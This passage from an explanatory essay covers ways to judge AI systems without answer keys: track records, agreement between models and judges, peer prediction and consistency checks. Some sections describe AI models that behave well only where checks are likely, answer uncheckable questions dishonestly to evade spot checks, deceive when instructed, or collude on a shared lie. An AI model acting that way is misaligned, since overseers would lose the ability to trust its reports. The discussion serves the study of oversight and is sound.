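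Changing a task's form can matter more than changing its difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models on simple versions of a task. With most training methods, the models improved on harder versions presented in the same form, but their gains were close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different form. Training in two stages helped with the change of form.

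In all these experiments, the researchers had the answers to the hard questions. If a task is expensive but possible to check, researchers can pay experts to spend days on each answer. If nobody can check the task, researchers can test transfer only between other tasks that people can check, and then have to assume that transfer extends to this one.

### From mathematics to philosophy

Much of philosophy lies beyond that last step, because nobody expects ever to see an answer key. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes a way to use track records even for such questions, and credits it to Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent AI systems that form their beliefs in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general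 theories. The developers would test them all on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the systems that did best and trust their answers.

The essay supports this with a comparison to humans. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, not for true philosophical beliefs, but they acquired a general ability to reason and have used it to learn things they cannot verify, such as that stars still exist after moving too far away for anyone to see. If practical reasoning let humans learn such things, reasoning that succeeds in mathematics and science might let an AI system learn more of them.

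The example of the stars is convincing, but it is close to physics. A reader commenting on the essay at Forethought argues that people believe in those stars because of well-tested physical laws, which give no reason to expect them to vanish. For harder philosophical questions, the comparison needs questions that humans have answered correctly, and philosophers disagree about which those are. The essay claims that one answer to a famous puzzle about probability is right and invites readers who disagree to substitute their own example.

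Bentham's Bulldog raises the main objection to the plan, which is that good reasoning may differ between the two domains. In science, simple theories have often predicted new observations well, so a system that gave simplicity a lot of weight might do best on the tests. In ethics, the same preference for simplicity would favour a theory with a single principle, such as that one should always produce as much pleasure as possible. Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity is a sign of truth in ethics, and no experiment in physics will settle that. Two systems could even get identical scores on every checkable question and give opposite answers about ethics, for example because they started from different moral intuitions. Their track records would then give no reason to prefer one to the other. As in the problem of the two hospitals, the same evidence would be compatible with very different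 accuracy.

The essay replies that the plan is about as close as people can get. If systems that reason superbly about everything else still cannot do philosophy, it is hard to see how anyone could be assured of the right answers. It adds that a superintelligent system's intuitions might be better than ours because it would be free of common human biases, such as the failure to grasp large numbers. Even if the first reply is correct and nobody has a better method, this one could still provide only weak evidence. The second reply is plausible for errors that people can recognise, such as treating a million deaths as hardly worse than a thousand, but it is less helpful where people cannot agree on which intuition is mistaken.

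Another reader objected that an evaluator can do more than extrapolate. She can adjust for how philosophy differs from the checkable subjects, or ask whether a system's rules of reasoning seem plausible in themselves. The author agreed in part, and suggested also testing the systems on philosophical questions where people are confident of the answer. Such questions would work like Cooke's seeds, which come from the expert's own field. But the answer key would consist of human opinions, probably only on the easier questions, since people are less often confident about hard ones. The reader replied that this left open how to decide which answers count as right.

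In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other subjects that lack quick checks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is right about the distant future can at least grade its short-term forecasts, but philosophy, and especially ethics, provides no such feedback even in the long run. Philosophers may come to agree on a view, but their agreement does not show that it is true. Carlsmith also thinks that some philosophical questions may have no objectively correct answer. For those, reliability as a share of true answers would be undefined, and an evaluator could ask only whether people would endorse the system's reasoning after careful reflection.

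He expects advanced AI systems to become capable of the kind of philosophy that people would endorse, but he is more worried about whether they will be disposed to do it. A good record in mathematics is some evidence of the capability, but a system that reasons carefully about a theorem may not take the same care over a moral question.

### When a system expects to be checked

A system may also behave differently when a check is likely. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The laboratory results were accurate, but repeating the test would not have revealed the emissions on the road.

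An AI model could learn to behave similarly without anyone intending it. If its developers reward correct answers on questions a program can check, and human approval on the rest, they train it to answer the checkable questions correctly and the others convincingly. A system with the goal of misleading people about some subject would have a further reason to be accurate wherever they could detect a false answer.

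Spot checks are a good defence if the evaluator can check whichever questions she picks. She can ask 1,000 questions, wait for all the answers and only then choose 100 at random to mark. The system cannot know which 100 she will choose, so if she finds no errors, that again puts its error rate on the whole 1,000 below about 3%. But if 300 of the questions are about what would have happened in 1914 without the wrong turn in Sarajevo, she can draw her sample only from the other 700. A system that recognises questions of that kind can answer all 300 carelessly or dishonestly, and the spot check will not detect it.

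## Agreement between systems as a proxy

An evaluator who cannot check a system's answers can put the same questions to other systems and see whether they agree. Patients do this when they ask a second doctor, and AI developers do it when they poll several models and keep the most common answer. Two systems may agree because both are right, but they may also agree because one copied the other or because both learned the same mistake.

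### A guru and his followers

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru and 1,000 followers all assert something, a novice has no more evidence for it than if the guru had spoken alone, because the followers would have agreed with him even if he had been wrong. This is true even though the followers, who share all his beliefs, are exactly as reliable as he is.

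Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem. Suppose Dr X diagnoses a disease in 80% of the patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. Her diagnosis then multiplies the odds that a patient has the disease by 80/20, or 4. If Dr Y makes the same diagnosis, that multiplies the odds by a further

(chance that Y agrees if X is right) / (chance that Y agrees if X is wrong)

This factor depends on how Dr Y reached her opinion:

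| Dr Y | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Further factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies X | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| agrees at random | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| reviews X's reasoning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| examines the patient herself | 80% | 20% | 4 |

The doctor who agrees at random contradicts X more often than not, so she is not a blind follower. But her agreement, like a blind follower's, adds no evidence that X is right, because she is no more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

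Y's agreement is therefore evidence only if she had some chance of noticing any mistake X made. She may have formed her view without X, like a second eyewitness, or she may have looked for objections X had not considered. Goldman thinks a novice can often presume something like this about scientists, who are expected to criticise each other's work.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should assume experts are independent unless they have evidence against it, which would let a novice judge by counting experts. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person. He thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders than evolutionary scientists do, so he argues that a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs should not side with the creationists even if they were the larger group. A novice can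 sometimes learn how each group formed its beliefs without knowing any biology.

### Three sources and no answer key

Under certain assumptions, an evaluator can work out how reliable each of three sources is from how often each pair agrees. Two sources give only one agreement rate, which is not enough to do this.

The questions must have yes/no answers, and the sources' errors must be conditionally independent. Each source must also be wrong equally often whether the true answer is yes or no. If a source is right with probability p, let b = 2p − 1. This is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for one that tosses a coin and −1 for one that is always wrong. If two sources agree with probability a, let c = 2a − 1. Multiplying out the earlier formula for the agreement rate then gives

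c₁₂ = b₁b₂

and likewise for the other two pairs. To find b₁, the evaluator multiplies the two equations that contain it and divides by the third:

b₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives b₁² = 0.64 and b₁ = 0.8, so source 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for source 2 and 70% for source 3.

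But 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8. If all three sources reversed every answer, they would agree with each other exactly as often as before, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit the same data. The evaluator needs outside information to choose between the two solutions, such as knowing that one of the sources is right more than half the time. She also needs a lot of questions. If sources 2 and 3 agreed on 57 of 100 questions instead of 62, a difference chance could easily produce, the formula would give source 1 an accuracy of 102%.

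Statisticians have used this idea for decades. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a more general method that allows more than two possible answers and lets a source make one kind of error more often than another. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each source makes each kind of error if those answers are right. It uses these rates to recalculate how likely each answer is, giving more weight to the better sources, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to panels of model judges and, of the two mirror-image solutions, chooses the one that agrees with the majority.

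In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two medical tests can be enough if doctors use both on two populations with different rates of disease. The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the rate of disease in each population. Each population falls into four groups (positive on both tests, on neither, or on just one of them), and three of the four shares determine the last, so the two populations supply six known numbers. This works only if each test is equally accurate in both populations and the tests' errors are conditionally independent.

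### When the sources share a textbook

Now suppose sources 1 and 2 are identical copies that are right 70% of the time, and source 3 is independent and right 80% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, so c₁₂ is 1. Each agrees with source 3 on 62% of the questions, so c₁₃ and c₂₃ are both 0.24. The formula gives b₁² = 1 and b₃² = 0.0576, so the estimated accuracy is 100% for the two copies and 62% for source 3, the most accurate source.

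In effect, the formula has treated the copies' shared answers as correct and scored source 3 against them. An evaluator might become suspicious of two sources that never disagree, but shared errors can be much harder to see. Suppose three students learned a subject from a textbook that gives the right answer to 70% of the questions. They remember its answer 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and otherwise give the opposite one. If their lapses of memory are independent of each other and of the textbook's errors, they agree with each other on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions, exactly as in the first example. The formula again rates them at 90%, 80% and 70%, but these ratings measure how well they remember the textbook, and they are right only 66%, 62% and 58% of the time.

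A fourth source lets the evaluator test the assumption of independence. Four sources have six pairwise agreement rates, and if their errors are independent, c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ must all be equal, since each is the product of all four values of b. If they differ by more than chance allows, the evaluator knows that something is wrong. The test would usually detect that two of the four sources are copies, but it would miss errors that all four share, such as those of four students who used the same textbook.

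*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes the shared errors of model judges to overlapping training data, similar designs and reused prompts, and includes this dependence in its calculation. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption that errors are independent and concludes that Dawid and Skene's method then cannot give a single figure for accuracy, which leaves only a range. That range can be very wide. For example, if three sources agree with each other at rates of 74%, 66% and 62%, and we assume nothing about their errors, any one of them could be always right or always wrong.

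Labelled examples can reduce the problem. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine two models' classifications of programmers' comments, and started the calculation from 400 comments that people had labelled. The agreement rate between only two models could not have determined how accurate each one was.

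### The doctors who agree most

An evaluator may not need a percentage if she only wants to know which of several people to consult. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, proposed choosing those who agree most with everyone else. Suppose two doctors have accuracies p₁ and p₂, and a third, whose accuracy is p, has judged the same cases. If errors are independent, the difference between the first two doctors' expected agreement with the third is

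(p₁ − p₂)(2p − 1)

So if the third doctor is right more than half the time, the more accurate of the other two will tend to agree with her more often. The evaluator can compare each doctor with all the others without knowing which ones are better than chance. The result holds as long as the others are right more than half the time on average.

Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four sets of yes/no decisions whose right answers were known, for example because later examinations had shown which patients had cancer. They ranked people by average agreement and by accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

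| Task | People | Cases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer | 40 dermatologists | 108 images | 0.83 |
| World events | 90 forecasters | 94 events | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 pairs | 0.84 |

About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to pick out good performers. Good performers made similar decisions, while poor ones made mistakes in many different ways. Decisions were moderately correlated between people in all four sets, so the method does not need perfect independence.

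This is strong evidence that agreement can be a useful proxy, but it comes from groups whose average accuracy was well above 50%, which Kurvers and colleagues could confirm because they had the answers. They did not find the positive link between agreement and accuracy on the cases that most people got wrong. The method can therefore identify someone who is accurate overall, but not someone who is right when nearly everyone else is wrong.

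They also warn that it can fail if some people's decisions are much more closely related than others', although they saw no sign of this in their data. For example, suppose the guru and four followers are right 60% of the time, and four independent people are right 80% of the time. The average accuracy is 69%, well above half. But the guru and his followers agree with the rest of the group 78% of the time on average, and the independent people only about 61%. An evaluator who chose the five people with the highest agreement would therefore choose the guru and his followers, who are the least accurate.

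### Language models make the same mistakes

Agreement between AI models is weaker evidence that an answer is true if the models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published results from two leaderboards of multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

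Models from the same developer or with the same basic design shared more errors, but models from different developers were not always independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Consulting both for a second opinion would have been almost like asking one model twice. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

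Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even after they allowed for developer and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues subtracted the agreement they would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy. They then divided by the most that this difference could be:

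(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more capable models overlapped more. Harder questions produced only slightly more overlap, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

The two papers do not provide independent evidence, because both used results from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Errors in the answer keys may also explain part of the pattern. If 5 answers in a key of 100 are wrong, two models that make no mistakes will each score 95%, and they will appear to "agree when both are wrong" every time. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors comes from the key. This could exaggerate the link between accuracy and shared errors, though it is unlikely to explain all the agreement between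 weaker models, which make many real mistakes.

### Taking a vote

Shared mistakes limit what an evaluator can gain by polling models. If 15 independent sources were each right on about 75% of yes/no questions, their majority vote would be right on 98%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions, and the most common answer was right only 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

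Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, report a similar result on five benchmarks. They found that various ways of polling, using up to 25 times the compute of a single answer, did not consistently improve accuracy. They contrast this with mathematics and programming, where generating more answers helps because a checker can reject the wrong ones.

Human crowds may also be less accurate than their reputation suggests. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that a crowd's average forecast is often only modestly better than a randomly chosen member's, and that people may remember the striking successes.

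*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that the answer that different models agree on can be better than the one preferred by a process reward model, which grades the steps of a solution. It attributes this to the lower correlation between the models' errors. When errors are unrelated, the votes for wrong answers are spread out, so the right answer gets the most votes. Related errors can give a wrong answer the majority.

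The form of the questions may explain part of the difference between these results. When the answer is a large number, as in FrontierMath, wrong answers seldom match, so two models that independently arrive at 48,317 are probably both right. A legal question with four options has only three wrong answers, and one of them may be much more plausible than the others. Agreement is weakest as evidence on yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer. If an evaluator asks ten models whether the First World War would have broken out without the wrong turn in Sarajevo and all ten answer yes, they may have been trained on the same historians.

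### Answers that are more popular than expected

A majority vote can easily get the capital of Pennsylvania wrong. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say Philadelphia because they know it is a large city in the state. Counting only the more confident people may not help either. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that people were more confident in answers that more people shared, whether or not those answers were right. When most people were wrong, taking the answer of the more confident person in each pair gave worse decisions than the better of the two made alone.

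In 2017 Drazen Prelec of MIT and his colleagues proposed a way to find the right answer when only a well-informed minority knows it. Each person answers a yes-or-no question and predicts how many others will say yes. The evaluator then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes and expect 75% of people to agree. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that many people get this wrong, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is about 73%, but only 65% actually say yes, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no", which is correct.

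The method works here because the people who know the answer can also predict the others' mistake, while the others don't expect anyone to know better. But the method can also pick a false answer. If 6% of a group believe that the moon landings were faked and the group on average expects only 4%, then "faked" is the surprisingly popular answer. In arguing for the method, Prelec assumes that people start from the same background beliefs and draw sensible conclusions from what they know about how others will answer. The moon-landing group violates that assumption, but an evaluator who didn't know the truth could not tell this from the votes.

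Kurvers and colleagues mention the method as a possible remedy for the cases their own approach gets wrong. An evaluator could use it on AI models by asking each one to answer and to predict the others' answers. But at least some models would have to be right where the majority is wrong. If every model has learned that Philadelphia is the capital, all of them will say yes and predict that the others will too, and no answer will be more popular than expected.

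### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores each participant by how well its answer helps predict the others' answers. Economists designed such schemes to get honest reports from people when nobody can check what they say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted one for language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

They give several models the same question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, then estimates how likely participant B was to give the answer it gave. It makes this estimate once without seeing participant A's answer and once after seeing it. A's score is

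log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

If A's answer raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, A scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%, A scores about −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants. The idea is that a participant who understands a difficult problem can help an observer guess both the right answer and the mistakes others are likely to make, while one who has misunderstood it cannot help anyone predict a better answer than its own.

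Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same background beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. Other equilibria may exist, but none has a higher expected payoff. They also prove an approximate version for models with different background beliefs, if there are many participants and many predicting models, all drawn from the same population.

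These theorems are about honesty, and an honest answer can be false. If most participants share a mistake, an answer that repeats it can help to predict the others' answers and earn a high score. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to participants who might lie than to those who might have learned something false.

The experiments were nevertheless encouraging. Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The answers came from four copies of the Llama model, one of which was instructed to deceive. The model that did the predicting had only 135 million parameters, but this method worked better than having a model judge with 7 billion parameters pick the better answers.

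In another test, the researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked how well each method's scores separated the two groups. When the copies were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, scores from ordinary model judges were worse than random guesses. Peer prediction still worked when the copies were over 100 times larger than the predicting model, and it worked better as the size gap grew.

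This is unusual among methods for overseeing stronger systems, but it does not show that a weak model can detect every lie a strong one might tell. The deceptive models were following an instruction in their prompt, and the questions came from school and university subjects on which an honest model is often right. The theorems also do not cover collusion, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. If all the participants agreed on the same lie, each would make the others easier to predict. The scores are also relative, so they can show that one model did better than another, but not what share of either model's answers is true.

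### Model judges

A model judge without an answer key compares a system's answers with its own, so its scores depend on which errors the two share. Suppose a judge and two systems are each right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions. The first system's errors are independent of the judge's, so the two agree on about 68 questions. The second system comes from the same developer as the judge, and both get the same 15 questions wrong, so they agree on 90. The judge scores the systems at 68% and 90%, even though they are equally reliable. Correcting for the judge's 80% accuracy, assuming independent errors, changes the first score to the correct 80% but the second to an impossible 117%.

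Goel and colleagues found this kind of bias when they had nine model judges grade written answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. They measured the models' accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge from the Qwen family gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice test and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, scores rose with a model's similarity to the judge, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores, because they did not test whether making a model more similar to a judge raises its score.

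Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, just as the 80% examiner underrated the 95% system. These errors tend to shrink the measured differences between systems, and they lower the scores of the best systems the most.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* points out that a common measure of disagreement within a panel is zero when the judges are unanimous, whether they are all right or all wrong. If the judges learned from mostly the same data, an evaluator should treat ten matching verdicts more like one opinion than ten.

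Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it marks, using questions with known answers. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that an error rate measured on one agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps) may be wrong for another, because a judge's error rate can depend on the steps it reads. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that when there are only a few labelled examples, using them to correct the whole panel's verdicts is usually better than using them to pick out the most accurate judges, since a judge that often errs in a known direction can still be informative.

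When the labelled examples don't cover the system being judged, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends reporting a range instead of a corrected score. There are no labelled examples for the questions about 1914. An evaluator could use labels from other kinds of question, but she would have to assume that the judge and the system share errors to the same extent on those questions as on the ones about 1914. Without some assumption about their errors, the system's reliability could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, even if the two agree on every answer.

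## Consistency and stated confidence as proxies

An evaluator who has only one system to study can still compare its answers with each other. Suppose the system says that the First World War would have broken out without the wrong turn in Sarajevo, and later says that it would not have. The evaluator knows that at least one of those answers is wrong, even if she can't tell which. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) notes that a perfectly accurate model must also be perfectly consistent. She learns much less when the answers agree, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time.

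### What contradictions prove

Suppose the evaluator takes 100 claims and asks the system whether each claim is true and, separately, whether its negation is true. For 20 of the 100 pairs, the system says yes to both. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so these pairs contain 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. In the other 80 pairs, the system says yes to one statement and no to the other, which means that it got both right or both wrong. It therefore has somewhere between 20 and 180 right answers out of 200, or between 10% and 90%. In general, if a system contradicts itself on a share d of the pairs,

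d/2 ≤ share of right answers ≤ 1 − d/2

A system that never contradicts itself could be right about everything or nothing, while one that always contradicts itself is right exactly half the time. The upper limit that contradictions place on accuracy is useful only for very inconsistent systems. To prove that a system is right less than 75% of the time, the evaluator would have to find contradictions in more than half the pairs.

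### Testing software without knowing the right output

Programmers often have to test a program without knowing what it should output. In 1998 T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed a way to do this in *Metamorphic Testing*. The tester runs the program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, she may not know the length of the shortest route between two points in a city, but if there are no one-way streets, it must be the same in both directions. If a route planner gives 7 km one way and 9 km the other, it has a fault.

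*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that once a tester has thought of a relation, it can be used to check any number of automatically generated inputs. The paper lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used the method. But a route planner would still pass if it added 10% to the length of every road, or if it answered "0 km" to every request.

With language, even a failed test may not prove an error, because the evaluator may be wrong about how the answers should be related. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that decides whether a text is positive or negative, where replacing a word with a synonym should not change the verdict. But calling a hotel "cheap" is less flattering than calling it "inexpensive", so a program could reasonably judge the two reviews differently. *Metamorphic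 Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that language models failed 18% of such tests on average. The researchers examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to answers that people cannot grade. They started with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Nobody can say what the right rating is, but even a beginner knows that some pairs of positions should get the same one. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the positions before and after it should get the same rating, because playing it cannot change who is winning.

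| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or mirroring a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then lowered the chance to 0% after Black played it. Increasing Leela's search to eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large failures when they used an algorithm to search for bad cases instead of picking positions at random.

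Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of cases, and GPT-3.5-turbo's in 52.6%. On a harder check, which used Bayes' theorem to compare four related forecasts, GPT-4 failed badly in 58.8% of cases and GPT-3.5-turbo in 68.6%. The researchers then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. This reduced its failures on opposites to 2.9%, but rewording a question now changed its forecast by more than 20 points in 17.3% of cases, up from 12.5%.

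In a third test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects with real criminal records. Fluri and colleagues made ten altered versions of each suspect's record, some with more or worse crimes. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model was fairly consistent here because each record contained only a few facts, so it could apply a simple rule. That rule could still be a bad one, since a judge who refused bail to everyone with a previous conviction would also pass this test perfectly.

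### Does inconsistency predict inaccuracy?

Contradictions prove only a minimum number of errors, but inconsistency could also serve as a proxy for overall error if less consistent systems make more errors. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether they do in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), using events whose outcomes were available to them but not to the models.

Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. If it will take bets at those odds, a trader can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents and pay out one dollar on the winner, for a sure profit of 20 cents. Their pricing rule gives a smaller profit. The forecaster is also certain to lose some accuracy, because its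 two forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 whoever wins, which is worse than the 0.25 that two forecasts of 50% would have scored. But the difference is tiny, so most of what determines its accuracy is still unknown.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models as forecasters, with and without instructions to reason first. They gave most of the forecasters 5,000 sets of related questions, based on forecasting websites and news articles, and used ten kinds of consistency check. They then calculated the correlation between the forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A high positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

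| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Reworded questions | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Opposites | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The first of these checks tests whether the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A equals the chance that both happen. This check may work well because a forecaster who knows nothing cannot easily pass it. Someone who answers 50% to everything is consistent on opposites and reworded questions but fails this check, because the chance of both should then be 25% and they answer 50%.

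A correlation of 0.92 is high, but it comes from a small group of forecasters. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that it arises partly because better models are better at both tasks. General ability does not seem to explain all of it, since scores on a broad academic test correlated less strongly with forecasting accuracy (0.55 and 0.38).

Paleka and colleagues repaired the forecasts of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, by replacing contradictory probabilities with the nearest consistent ones. The repaired forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but neither their accuracy nor their results on other checks reliably improved. A developer who trained a model on these checks could therefore raise its scores on them without making it more accurate, an example of Goodhart's law.

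Newer studies of other tasks have also had mixed results. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gave four models the same tasks repeatedly and compared each model's steps across runs. All four were right more often on tasks where they took similar steps each time. But on the 36 hardest of the 200 tasks, the pattern reversed for three of the four. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) asked small models medical questions in several styles and found no clear link between a model's consistency and its accuracy. The most consistent model, Gemma 2, was also the least accurate, with 33% to 43.5% of its answers right.

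Asking a model the same question repeatedly can provide no information about its accuracy. A model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three small models pick the best of five answers, 100 times for each question. At a temperature of 1, the models' scores on a standard measure of repeatability ranged from 0.46 to 0.72. At a temperature of 0, every model scored a perfect 1 because it produced the same output each time, not because its judgments had become more accurate.

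### An index of expertise

Psychologists have also tried to use consistency to recognise human experts. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* notes that fields which need experts seldom have a "gold standard" to compare people with. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an alternative in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argued that an expert must do two things: respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar cases. Their index is

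discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination matters because anyone can be consistent by giving every case the same rating. Suppose three doctors rate three X-rays for signs of disease on a scale from 0 to 10, and each doctor sees every X-ray twice without being told that they repeat. A doctor's discrimination is the variance of their average ratings for the three X-rays, and their inconsistency is the average variance between their two ratings of the same X-ray.

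| | Healthy lung | Mild disease | Severe disease | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Dr B | 4, 6 | 5, 7 | 5, 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Dr C | 8, 7 | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 18 |

The index correctly rates Dr A above Dr B, who is mostly guessing. But Dr C, who has learned to read the X-rays backwards, scores as high as Dr A. An employer who ranked job applicants by height could also score very well, because heights differ between applicants and stay the same when he measures them again.

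Weiss and Shanteau call the two properties necessary for expertise, which is compatible with these examples. Their index separated experts from non-experts in two studies, so it can expose people who are guessing. But an evaluator who wants to rule out that a doctor is like Dr C needs some other reason to think the doctor's rule is right.

### The No-Data Algorithm

De Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, claims that the No-Data Algorithm can establish, without an answer key, whether a system that labels items, such as a model judge, can identify the correct labels. The idea comes from cryptography, where one party can prove that it knows a secret without revealing it.

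He assumes that each label follows from a rubric (a list of yes/no criteria) and a rule for combining the criteria. In his first experiment, the items were strings of zeros and ones. The three criteria were whether a string has an even number of ones, whether it starts with a zero or contains 10101 but not both, and whether it has more than five ones. The majority of the criteria determined the correct label. The string 0110 meets the first two, so its label is 1.

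For each item, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The system proposes a label and produces a second item that it claims is similar, such as 0011. It cannot change either afterwards.
2. A verifier, which may be another program, picks one of two challenges at random. One breaks compound criteria into their parts and checks that every part of the first item has a counterpart in the second that gives the same results. The other checks that the whole criteria give the same results for both items.
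3. If the system fails, the algorithm records a failure for that item. If it passes, the two start again, for up to r rounds.

The algorithm can also flip some labels after a failure, but de Wynter recommends judging a system by the share of items it passes.

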